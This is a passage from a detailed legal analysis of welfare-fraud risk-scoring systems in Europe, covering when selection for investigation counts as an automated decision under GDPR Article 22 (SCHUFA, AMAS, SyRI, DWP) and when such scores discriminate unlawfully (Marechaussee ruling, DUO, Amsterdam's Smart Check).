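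For a Spanish fraud agency, the most important part of the judgment is probably a short passage on another exception in Spanish law, which lets public bodies withhold information to protect their work of supervision, inspection and control. This is the obvious ground for keeping a fraud model secret. One of the lower courts in the BOSCO case had mentioned the exception without explaining why it applied, so the Supreme Court rejected it. The Supreme Court did not consider what should happen when an agency properly explains why the exception applies.

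Such an agency would still have to justify its refusal in the particular case and show that it was proportionate. Spanish law also provides for partial access when an exception covers only some of the information, unless what remains would be misleading or meaningless. If the agency proved that people could easily manipulate the water-use indicator, it might be allowed to withhold that one, but it would need a separate reason to withhold the others.

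## Is choosing someone for investigation an automated decision?

The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case applies when an organisation makes an automated decision about someone, as Article 22 of the GDPR defines it. A fraud agency will usually say that it makes no such decisions, because its software only picks files and officials do the rest. The Hague court did not rule on that defence. Later judgments have weakened it considerably, but they concern bank loans and support for job seekers, which both differ from fraud selection.

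### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold together:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, says a decision may include "a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- **It rests solely on automated processing.** Profiling counts as automated processing, but using a profile does not by itself make a decision "solely" automated.
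- **It has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.** Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The effect of opening a file is much less obvious.

The article is worded as a person's "right" not to be subject to such a decision, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if the person never objects (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023, paragraph 52).

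The three exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law that lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency normally needs the last. Recital 71 lists "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring and prevention" among the purposes for which a law may allow automated decisions.

Governments can cite that passage as evidence that EU legislators wanted to permit automated fraud checks. But it also helps claimants, because fraud monitoring would not need an exception if it could never involve an automated decision.

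The exception for decisions authorised by law also requires safeguards. Article 22 expressly grants the rights to human intervention, to comment and to contest the decision only where the decision rests on a contract or consent. But in paragraph 66 the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The SyRI legislation would have had difficulty meeting this standard, since the Rotterdam woman could not contest a flag that nobody had told her about. But Article 23 allows restrictions on Article 22 on the same terms as on the right of access.

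### What the Hague court said about risk reports

The claimants in the SyRI case argued that a risk report was an automated decision because no human intervened meaningfully before the Inspectorate issued it. They did not count removing false positives as meaningful intervention. The State denied that the report was an automated decision and added that SyRI met all the exceptions anyway. It presumably meant that the SyRI legislation met all the conditions for the exception based on law, since consent is also an exception and nobody had asked residents for it.

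The Hague District Court held that SyRI was not intended to have legal effects, but that a risk report had a similarly significant effect on a person's private life (paragraph 6.59). It relied partly on guidelines from a group of European data protection authorities. Their criteria are whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact lasts, and, at the extreme, whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The court also based its finding on the fact that a report could stay on file for two years.

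The court left the rest of the definition and the exceptions undecided (6.60). The hardest open point was the word "solely", because analysts examined every potential hit before it became a risk report. The claimants would have had a strong case that this review was a formality if analysts dismissed only one hit in a hundred, but not if they dismissed half.

### When a score counts as a decision

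SCHUFA is a German company that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will repay a loan, and sells the scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse took no action, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

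The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that the score itself can be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation (46), and nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score. The score affected OQ significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low (48).

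The judges wanted to close a gap in legal protection (61–63). If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The ruling therefore does not make every score a decision. Anyone using the ruling against a fraud agency has to show how officials treat the agency's scores, and the agency usually holds that evidence.

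### Applying the test to fraud selection

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims and its model flags 1,000. Officials investigate 950 of these. They also investigate 99 of the other 99,000, mostly after tip-offs. Of the 950 people flagged and investigated, 190 lose some or all of their benefit.

A claimant's lawyer would say that the relevant decision is the choice to investigate. Officials investigated 95% of the flagged claims and 0.1% of the others, so they followed the score about as closely as the banks did. An official may examine the file carefully, but the score determined which file the official opened. Calling the selection only a preparatory step repeats the argument that the CJEU rejected in paragraph 61.

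The government's lawyer would say that the relevant decision is the one about the benefit. Officials left the benefit unchanged in 80% of the investigations the model prompted, whereas the banks refused nearly everyone with a low score. The agency also runs its own model, so it could explain the score, and there is no gap like the one between SCHUFA, which produced the scores, and the banks that used them.

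That last point is weaker than it seems, because an agency that can explain its model may still refuse to do so if the law does not require it to. The flagged person is then no better off than OQ.

Otherwise both lawyers describe the same figures correctly, and the outcome probably depends on what the agency does after selecting a person. If it freezes her payments during the investigation, the selection clearly has a significant effect on her. The Hague court thought two years in a register was a significant enough effect. A letter asking for one bank statement might not be, particularly if the agency deletes the flag once she replies. Article 22 could therefore apply to one agency's use of a model and not to another agency's use of the same model.

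### Austria's employment service

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied it to a public body, the Austrian employment service, which had been developing a model called AMAS since 2016. AMAS estimated how likely a job seeker was to work for a certain number of days within a set period, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case. It ignored motivation, debts, addiction and housing. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the groups determined which support people could get.

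AMAS was due to become compulsory for advisers in January 2021. The Austrian data protection authority banned it from that date unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but considered the guidelines unenforceable and feared that busy advisers would just copy the result. A lower court lifted the ban in December 2020 because the advisers made the final decision.

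The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. In paragraph 80 it held that an adviser's final say does not rule out an automated decision, because the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still have been decisive. The lower court had to reconsider the case because it had not established what else advisers took into account and how much weight they gave it.

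The Austrian judges also accepted that the general statute on the employment service was a sufficient legal basis for ordinary data processing, even though it does not mention an algorithm, because it describes the service's task and lists the data clearly enough. But if AMAS made automated decisions, the statute would not be enough, because it contains no provision that authorises them with safeguards (84). The judges left it to the lower court to examine whether a suitable basis existed elsewhere.

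The invented city with twelve published indicators has only a general power to check benefits. On the Austrian reasoning, that power might be enough as long as officials really choose whom to check. It would no longer be enough once officials were in effect just following the score, even if the indicators stayed the same.

The employment service won in the end. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that on 1 September 2025 the lower court found no breach of the GDPR. According to PPC Land's account of the ruling, advisers were thoroughly trained, could correct the result, and always interviewed the job seeker before assessing her prospects. The win did little good because the service had already had to delete its AMAS data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* calls the project "definitively dead".

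This outcome is unlikely to help a fraud agency much. The agency can train its staff and let them overrule the model, but it can hardly interview people before deciding whom to investigate. Austrian advisers had met job seekers before assessing them, whereas a fraud official may know nothing about a person except that the model flagged them.

In a later case about credit reports, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated that a result falls under Article 22 if it plays a decisive role in a decision about someone. It also held that the right to an explanation of the logic under Article 15(1)(h) applies only to automated decisions. This leaves little room in Austria for the argument that the words "at least in those cases" extend the right to other profiling. A flagged person there can still ask for her data, but to use this provision to find out how the model works, she must show that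 the selection falls under Article 22.

### Do officials follow the score?

Under the SCHUFA test, how people respond to a score matters legally. Some of the best evidence on this comes from child welfare offices in the United States. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in Douglas County, Colorado, that decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20. The score used 460 variables to predict the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years.

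The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. Teams with access to the score looked at it after discussing each case. If it matched their view, they moved on. They tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score contradicted their view, they usually explained why the model was wrong, for example because it gave too much weight to a family's history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

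They also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Each extra point was associated with an estimated change of −0.02 in the log-odds of an investigation, with a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.06. Over ten points, that interval is consistent with the odds falling by more than 60% or rising by nearly 80%. The transcripts are more convincing than the regression, although the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

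Scores had more influence in a larger experiment. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026) reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

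The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both decisions that changed in Douglas County followed high scores (16 and 20). An agency's average rate of agreement with its model can therefore be misleading for Article 22 purposes, because officials might disagree with the model in half of all cases and still follow it almost every time the score is very high. In a fraud system, the people with very high scores are the ones who get flagged.

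The Douglas County transcripts also cast some doubt on whether training, which counted in the Austrian service's favour, is an effective safeguard. All the caseworkers had taken a compulsory three-hour course, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used.

Neither study shows how officials would treat a fraud flag. A child welfare team starts with a report, from a teacher or nurse for example, and can form its own opinion of it. Officials selecting people for a fraud investigation may have only the flag. The Douglas County teams also saw the score last, whereas a fraud investigator usually knows from the start that the file is suspicious.

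An agency could use a similar experiment to measure how much its officials depend on the score. It could mix 1,000 flagged files with ordinary ones and show officials the scores for only a random half of the flagged files. If officials investigated 475 of the 500 flagged files with a visible score and 150 of the 500 without, showing the score would have raised the investigation rate from 30% to 95%. That result would give a judge much better evidence of whether officials draw "strongly" on the score than a manual saying that staff make the final decision.

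### Britain's benefit reviews

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, has given carefully limited answers to questions about its models. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion had been upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The department gave no figures in its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but said it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

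The word "directly" matters because the DWP does use machine learning to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are available to people waiting for their first payment. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* describes a tool that identifies higher-risk claims, which officials then investigate. In 2025 the department said this was its only machine-learning model in live use at scale. It said the model was about three times better than a control group at finding high-risk advances, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*.

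The October answer may still be accurate, perhaps because the department doesn't regard a check on an advance as a fraud investigation, or because an agent always decides whether to refer the case. But the SCHUFA test depends less on who forwards the file than on how strongly that person relies on the score.

The DWP's published figures don't settle this, because they don't show what share of flagged requests agents rejected. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter from the department's most senior official, who wrote that over three years agents had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 advance requests that the model had identified as high-risk. This shows that people took the final step. If the model flagged 7,500 requests, agents rejected 93% of them, which is close to what the German banks did, but if it flagged 70,000, they rejected only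 10%.

The department also used to pause claims during these checks, but stopped after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, the BBC reports. Ending the pauses probably also made its legal position safer, because a delay in payment can be serious for someone with no savings, and the pauses began before any official had found a problem.

The newest model concerns Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. In December 2024 a minister said that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to help select them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions, but that researchers warn the model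 could disadvantage some claimants.

This is consistent with the October answer only if a review is different from a fraud investigation. They do differ, because many incorrect claims are honest mistakes. But a claimant under review still has to show that her claim is correct, and the review may lead to a fraud investigation.

How the test works in practice would matter most, and "Staff will make all the decisions" could describe two different arrangements. If the model ranks the claims and staff approve the first 500, the model has in effect made the selection. The department has a much better argument that people made it if the model suggests 5,000 claims and staff read the files, choose 500 and record their reasons.

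### New rules in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because the CJEU delivered it after Brexit, but they may take it into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also replaces Article 22 in UK law with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

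The Act also relaxes the general prohibition. Organisations may make significant automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A claimant who proves that an automated selection affected her significantly may therefore get these safeguards but be unable to stop the system.

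The new wording helps clarify how much an official has to do, but it doesn't help resolve the disagreement between the two lawyers. An official who spends an hour on a flagged claim is meaningfully involved in the decision about the benefit, but she may have had no part in choosing that claim from 100,000 others. A British judge would still have to determine which of these two decisions the law refers to.

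The EU may change its rules too. The Datenschutzbehörde, the authority that banned AMAS, summarises a package the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 in its *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025). The Commission's draft of Article 22 sets out when automated decisions are allowed, rather than giving people a right not to be subject to them. The main practical change is that a company could use an automated decision for a contract even where a person could have made it. A benefits agency would still need a law that allows automated decisions and includes safeguards, and the draft does not say whether selecting someone for investigation is a decision.

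Another part of the package could matter more for systems that work with coded files. It would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the people concerned. A contractor that scored benefit files without access to the key could then argue that the GDPR, including Article 22, did not apply to its work, though the agency that matched the codes to names would still be covered. The foundation that ran SyRI's first phase could not have used this argument, because it held the key file. The current rules stay in force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the changes.

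## When does a risk score discriminate unlawfully?

The SyRI court found a risk of bias that it could not check, but it did not find that discrimination had occurred (paragraphs 6.93–6.94). The risk was enough to count against the legislation under Article 8. A discrimination claim, however, needs evidence that a group actually fares worse, and the group must usually be one that the law protects.

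### Direct and indirect discrimination

An agency discriminates directly when it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by adding two points to the score of everyone with a Turkish background. It discriminates indirectly when it uses a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it cannot justify the rule. Claimants alleging indirect discrimination do not have to prove that anyone meant to harm them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. The EU's Court of Justice found that the rules indirectly discriminated against women, who made up more than 80% of those workers.

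Under the Dutch human rights institute's guidance, *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2025), a risk profile that distinguishes by race or nationality needs an objective justification. The agency must have a legitimate aim, and the profile must be suitable for achieving it. There must be no less harmful alternative, and the disadvantages must be in proportion to the expected results.

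The institute adds that agencies must show in each specific case that their profiling works, even where nobody alleges discrimination. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the SyRI judgment, which found no duty to establish effectiveness beforehand. But once a claimant has shown that a profile disadvantages a protected group, the agency will have difficulty showing that the profile is suitable without evidence that it works.

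### Ethnicity at the border

The most important Dutch ruling on race in risk profiles concerns the Marechaussee, a military police force that checks some travellers from other Schengen countries for illegal residence. Its officers could use ethnic appearance as an indicator if they combined it with others. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023), the Court of Appeal of The Hague overturned that judgment and prohibited selection based wholly or partly on race.

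The court applied a "but for" test, asking whether officers would have selected the person if the ethnic characteristic had been absent. The State argued that officers used ethnicity only where necessary and gave it no more weight than other indicators. The court replied in paragraph 8.15 that a characteristic cannot be necessary and also make no difference to the selection. In one of the State's examples, officers see two people of Asian appearance walking between parked lorries at three in the morning. On the State's account, their appearance was necessary, so the officers would not have stopped them without it.

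The government must justify such a distinction, and for race or ethnicity it needs "very weighty reasons". If ethnicity was decisive, no justification is possible (8.7). The court added that the State's justification would have failed anyway, because the State had not shown that appearance is any indication of nationality. *Royal Netherlands Military Constabulary finally banned from profiling based on ethnicity* (2023), published by Houthoff, the law firm of one of the claimants' lawyers, reports that the State did not take the case further, so the ban is final.

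The test is easy to apply to a points table. Suppose the cut-off is 6 and a model adds 2 points for a particular ethnic background. Someone who scores 7 with those points would score 5 without them, so her background was decisive. Someone who scores 9 with them would still score 7 without them, and the agency might say that it treated him no differently. That defence would fail if an organisation sought a ban on the model's future use, because the organisation would only have to show a realistic risk that ethnicity will be decisive for someone (8.9 and 9.1).

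The ruling helps much less with models that leave out ethnicity, as most welfare models do. If a model uses a person's neighbourhood but not her ethnic background, changing only her background leaves her score the same. The model therefore passes the "but for" test even if it selects people of her background three times as often as others. The claimants also asked for an order against indirect discrimination, but the court rejected that request because it was unclear what the order would add to the ban, so it never examined neutral indicators.

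### Which rules cover benefit checks

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights. Someone challenging a system like SyRI has little difficulty meeting this condition, because the use of her data already falls under Article 8. The Court of Appeal relied instead on Protocol 12, which has no such limit. The Netherlands has ratified it, but Britain, France, Germany and Sweden have not.

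EU law covers fewer grounds. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies to social security and other social protection. A 1979 directive requires equal treatment of men and women in statutory schemes for risks such as sickness and unemployment, but leaves out most family benefits and general social assistance. The directive that covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation deals with employment and excludes payments from state social security schemes. A disabled person who thinks a benefits model singles her out therefore must rely mainly on national law or the Convention.

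The EU court interprets ethnic origin narrowly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017) it held that a lender did not discriminate on ethnic grounds when it asked customers born outside the EU and EFTA for extra identification, because a country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. A government could argue that "non-European migration background" is also too broad to count as ethnic origin under the directive. That argument is weaker under the Convention, which also lists national origin.

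If the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the agency, which must then disprove it or justify the difference. Those facts can be statistics. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted school figures as sufficient to shift the burden in a case about the placement of Roma children in special schools.

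Secrecy can also count against the agency. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU court held that if an employer's pay system is completely opaque and a worker shows that women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A claimant could use this reasoning against a secret risk model without knowing any of its indicators, but she would still need figures showing an average difference between groups. The SyRI claimants had no such figures, and the government may not have had them either, because the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity.

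### Why poverty and neighbourhood are harder grounds

The EU equality directives do not mention poverty. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open-ended list of grounds that includes "property", "social origin" and "other status", so a claimant can at least allege discrimination based on poverty. But courts demand very weighty reasons for distinctions by ethnicity, and usually give governments much more freedom when a distinction between richer and poorer people follows from social policy. A claimant would also have difficulty finding a comparison group within social assistance, where everyone has a low income.

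Education also seems to have little protection under Dutch discrimination law, since the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, in a separate opinion for the Dutch government, saw reason to add it to the protected grounds for goods and services. French discrimination law is unusual in listing both place of residence and economic vulnerability as protected grounds.

A neighbourhood can still matter as a proxy, meaning a fact that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two often occur together. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, of whom 25,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and it applies a system like SyRI to one district where 6,000 of the 10,000 residents belong to that minority. The system then scores 24% of the city's minority residents and about 5% of everyone else. A claimant from that district would be wise to base her complaint on ethnic origin and use her postcode as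 evidence.

The EU court considered a similar issue in *CHEZ* (2015). To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read hers. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and could be indirect discrimination if it had not. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the company needed evidence of tampering and had to show that no less offensive method would work. It would have been appropriate to ask similar questions about the State's use of SyRI only in problem districts.

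### Three figures from the same checks

In the following invented example, group B is an ethnic minority and both groups receive the same benefit.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipients** | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| **Selected for investigation** | 400 | 300 |
| **Selected, with an irregularity** | 100 | 60 |
| **Selection rate** | 5% | 15% |
| **Hit rate among those selected** | 25% | 20% |
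| **Share of the whole group wrongly investigated** | 3.75% | 12% |

The court should start with the selection rates, because the claimant objects to being selected for investigation, and people in group B are three times as likely to be selected. When weighing the harm, the court can use the shares wrongly investigated, which show how many people went through an investigation for nothing. The hit rates are more relevant to justification, since they measure how productive the investigations were.

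An agency will often start with the hit rates, which look similar, and could argue that a flag means about the same for either group. A claimant might answer that group B's hit rate is lower, so the agency is too quick to suspect its members. Neither argument is strong here, because the gap in hit rates is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance, whereas the gap in selection rates is about 16 standard errors.

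The table also doesn't show how many people have irregularities that nobody investigated, which the court needs to know. The agency could estimate this with random checks. Suppose these checks find irregularities in 4% of group A, with two possible results for group B.

| | Group A (4%) | Group B, if 4% | Group B, if 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People with an irregularity** | 320 | 80 | 240 |
| **Share of them the agency found** | 31% | 75% | 25% |
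| **Share of the others it investigated** | 3.9% | 12.5% | 13.6% |

If the true rate is 4% in both groups, people's conduct doesn't explain why the agency selects group B three times as often, and the agency would probably lose. If the rate in group B is 12%, the agency can argue that it selects each group in proportion to its rate of irregularities. This is a much better defence, but the model improves on random selection far less in group B. A flagged file in group A is about six times as likely to contain an irregularity as a random file from that group (25% against 4%), while in group B it is only 1.7 times as likely (20% against 12%). The model does little in group B beyond selecting more people, which is hard to call suitable.

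No adjustment will make all the figures equal if the groups' true rates differ. Let $p$ be the share of a group with an irregularity, $h$ the hit rate and $d$ the share of irregularities found. The share of people without an irregularity whom the agency investigates is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-h}{h}\times d$$

If two groups have the same $h$ and $d$ but a different $p$, the result must differ between them unless the model makes no wrong selections. An agency can therefore nearly always find a measure on which its model looks fair, though a claimant can usually find another on which it looks unfair.

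### What would justify the gap?

The court has to decide whom to compare before it considers reasons. Suppose the agency looks only for hidden partners, so it investigates only people who receive the higher benefit for singles. Group A has 2,000 such people and group B has 1,500. If the agency selects 400 from group A and 300 from group B, the rate is 20% in both groups and the gap disappears. The agency would call this the proper comparison, because couples cannot commit that kind of fraud. The claimant would reply that couples can hide income, and that the agency chose to look for the kind of fraud that puts group B under suspicion. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Eindhoven's university paper Cursor, explains that statistical methods cannot determine what the reference population should be.

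If a gap remains, the agency has to justify whatever causes it. In the border case, the State argued that checks would become useless if officers stopped working from information. The Court of Appeal answered that the question was whether officers needed to use ethnicity (8.22). The same approach would suit a risk score. If a model finds 160 irregularities with a neighbourhood indicator and 152 without it, the agency can rely only on the eight extra cases to justify the extra disadvantage the indicator causes.

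The definition of an irregularity also matters. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which the computer scientist Hilde Weerts wrote for the human rights institute, points out that some groups may make more honest mistakes, for example because Dutch is not their first language. If 45 of the 60 irregularities in group B were errors on a form, a clearer form might prevent them and intrude much less than 300 investigations.

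Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) suggests another alternative. It accepts checks on a factual discrepancy in a person's own file, such as an income that differs from the employer's figure, but objects to estimating someone's risk from how similar people behaved. A bank looks for payments that are unusual for one cardholder, while a welfare agency often looks for households that are unusual compared with others, and such households may be more common in some groups. For example, a sudden drop in water use at one address is better evidence about that address than a comparison with the city average, which also catches people who have always been frugal. Amnesty acknowledges that factual checks can still fall more heavily on one group, so the agency would have to test them as well.

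### DUO and the students who lived near their parents

A risk score can be simple and still discriminate. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a score to help decide which students' addresses to check, because students who lived away from their parents received a higher grant. The score ran from 0 to 180 and depended only on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents scored higher. Officials wrote the rules themselves, without machine learning.

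DUO at first said that origin played no role because the algorithm did not contain it, according to Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*. The data did not include origin, but the algorithm's effects still differed by origin. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that the education ministry later explained this by saying that students with a migration background tended to live closer to home.

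Holstege and colleagues examined the 2014 scores of 214,599 students. They had no record of individual students' backgrounds, so they used a program to sort the students into clusters with different rates of high-risk scores. They then used national statistics to estimate the mix of backgrounds in each cluster.

| | Share of students | Scored as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
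| **Cluster 1** | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| **Cluster 2** | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| **Cluster 3** | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

Everyone in the first cluster attended university, while students in the third were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The estimates cannot show how DUO treated any particular student, but the pattern is clear enough to require an explanation. Holstege and colleagues compared which students the score selected rather than where it erred, partly because DUO had checked the true situation of only 3,179 students.

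Vocational education and living nearby both raised a student's score, and both were more common among students with a non-European background. Age had the opposite effect, because younger students scored higher but students over 22 were more likely to have that background. Removing age from the score might therefore have widened the gap. An agency that tests its indicators one by one and deletes the suspicious ones can make matters worse, because people are scored on all the indicators combined.

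Staff also contributed to the problem through the way they chose students for closer examination, the accountancy firm PwC found in an investigation requested by the education minister (DutchNews.nl, 2024). *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports Statistics Netherlands figures showing that students of non-European descent received more visits even when their risk scores were low. TU/e cites a finding that staff manually selected these students for a home visit six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed the staff's role, which also weakens the usual assurance that a human makes the final choice.

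DUO would have had difficulty justifying the algorithm. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, researchers found that several of its risk factors did not work, contrary to what the agency had assumed. The minister stopped the use of the algorithm and apologised for indirect discrimination, and the government announced €61 million in compensation. Because the government conceded, the case is strong evidence of what can go wrong but not a court precedent. It also does not cover Dutch vocational students with no migration background, who scored higher because of their education, a much weaker ground for a claim.

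### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid all this with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected applications for social assistance for further investigation. It used 15 variables, none of which recorded gender, ethnic background or another protected characteristic. The city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. (Rotterdam, by contrast, told the same journalists that it had never run the code meant to test its model for this.)

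The city trained Smart Check on past investigations and then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The original model gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged** | 39.60% | 33.33% |
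| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group** | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| **Flagged, among those who needed no investigation** | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Only the second row favours non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It gave old cases different weights depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, then retrained the model. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

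This method also raises a legal question, because the city used nationality to decide how much each old case counted. The finished model did not use it, so two applicants with identical files would get the same score whatever their nationality. That makes direct discrimination harder to claim, though a Dutch applicant might still object to how the city set the weights. Dutch law allows some preferential treatment to reduce the actual disadvantages of women and ethnic minorities, but it is unclear whether this covers adjusting a fraud model.

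In the summer of 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, while the share that proved necessary hardly improved, and the city abandoned the model.

The cut-off was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, compared with about 7% under the normal procedure, so the model flagged too many people. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed. The journalists also note that the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

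The city gives a more favourable account in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*. It says that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and assesses applications better. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still contains these claims. They may accurately describe the test before the pilot, but a judge should ask for results from the version in use, on the people it was used on.

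### Sweden and Britain

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2024 journalists working with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a university degree. The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law and declined to disclose how the model worked.

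Only some of those findings are useful under the EU directives, which do not protect people on the basis of income or education. Sex is a protected ground, but the 1979 directive excludes most family benefits, and this may be one. Swedish claimants would have a stronger claim under Sweden's Discrimination Act, which covers social insurance. If women claim this benefit more often than men, more of the people selected would be expected to be women, so a court would need to compare the selection rates of female and male claimants.

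In early 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed the fairness of the model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances. It found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department released the analysis after a freedom of information request but blacked out details such as which age groups and nationalities the model selected more often. The department had not yet analysed race, sex or religion, among other characteristics.

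The Equality Act 2010 covers age, disability and nationality when a public body carries out its functions, but not marital status. The department said the results raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision on a payment. That does not address how the model selects requests for checks. If it sends 15% of one nationality's requests for checks and 5% of another's, the first group faces more checks and possibly longer waits, even if officials then treat every request fairly. The department may have a good justification for such a difference, since it says the model does much better than a control group, but that is an overall figure. The model could perform that well across all claimants while doing hardly better than chance for one nationality.

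## Have laws passed since 2020 settled the open points?

Laws passed since 2020 have settled some of the open points, though mostly for the future. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to assess and partly disclose many welfare-fraud models, but not before December 2027. It probably doesn't cover models that officials write by hand. The Dutch Partnerships Act bans algorithms whose results nobody can check, but it deals mainly with organised crime and contains no general rules for benefit checks.

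### Is a points table "AI"?

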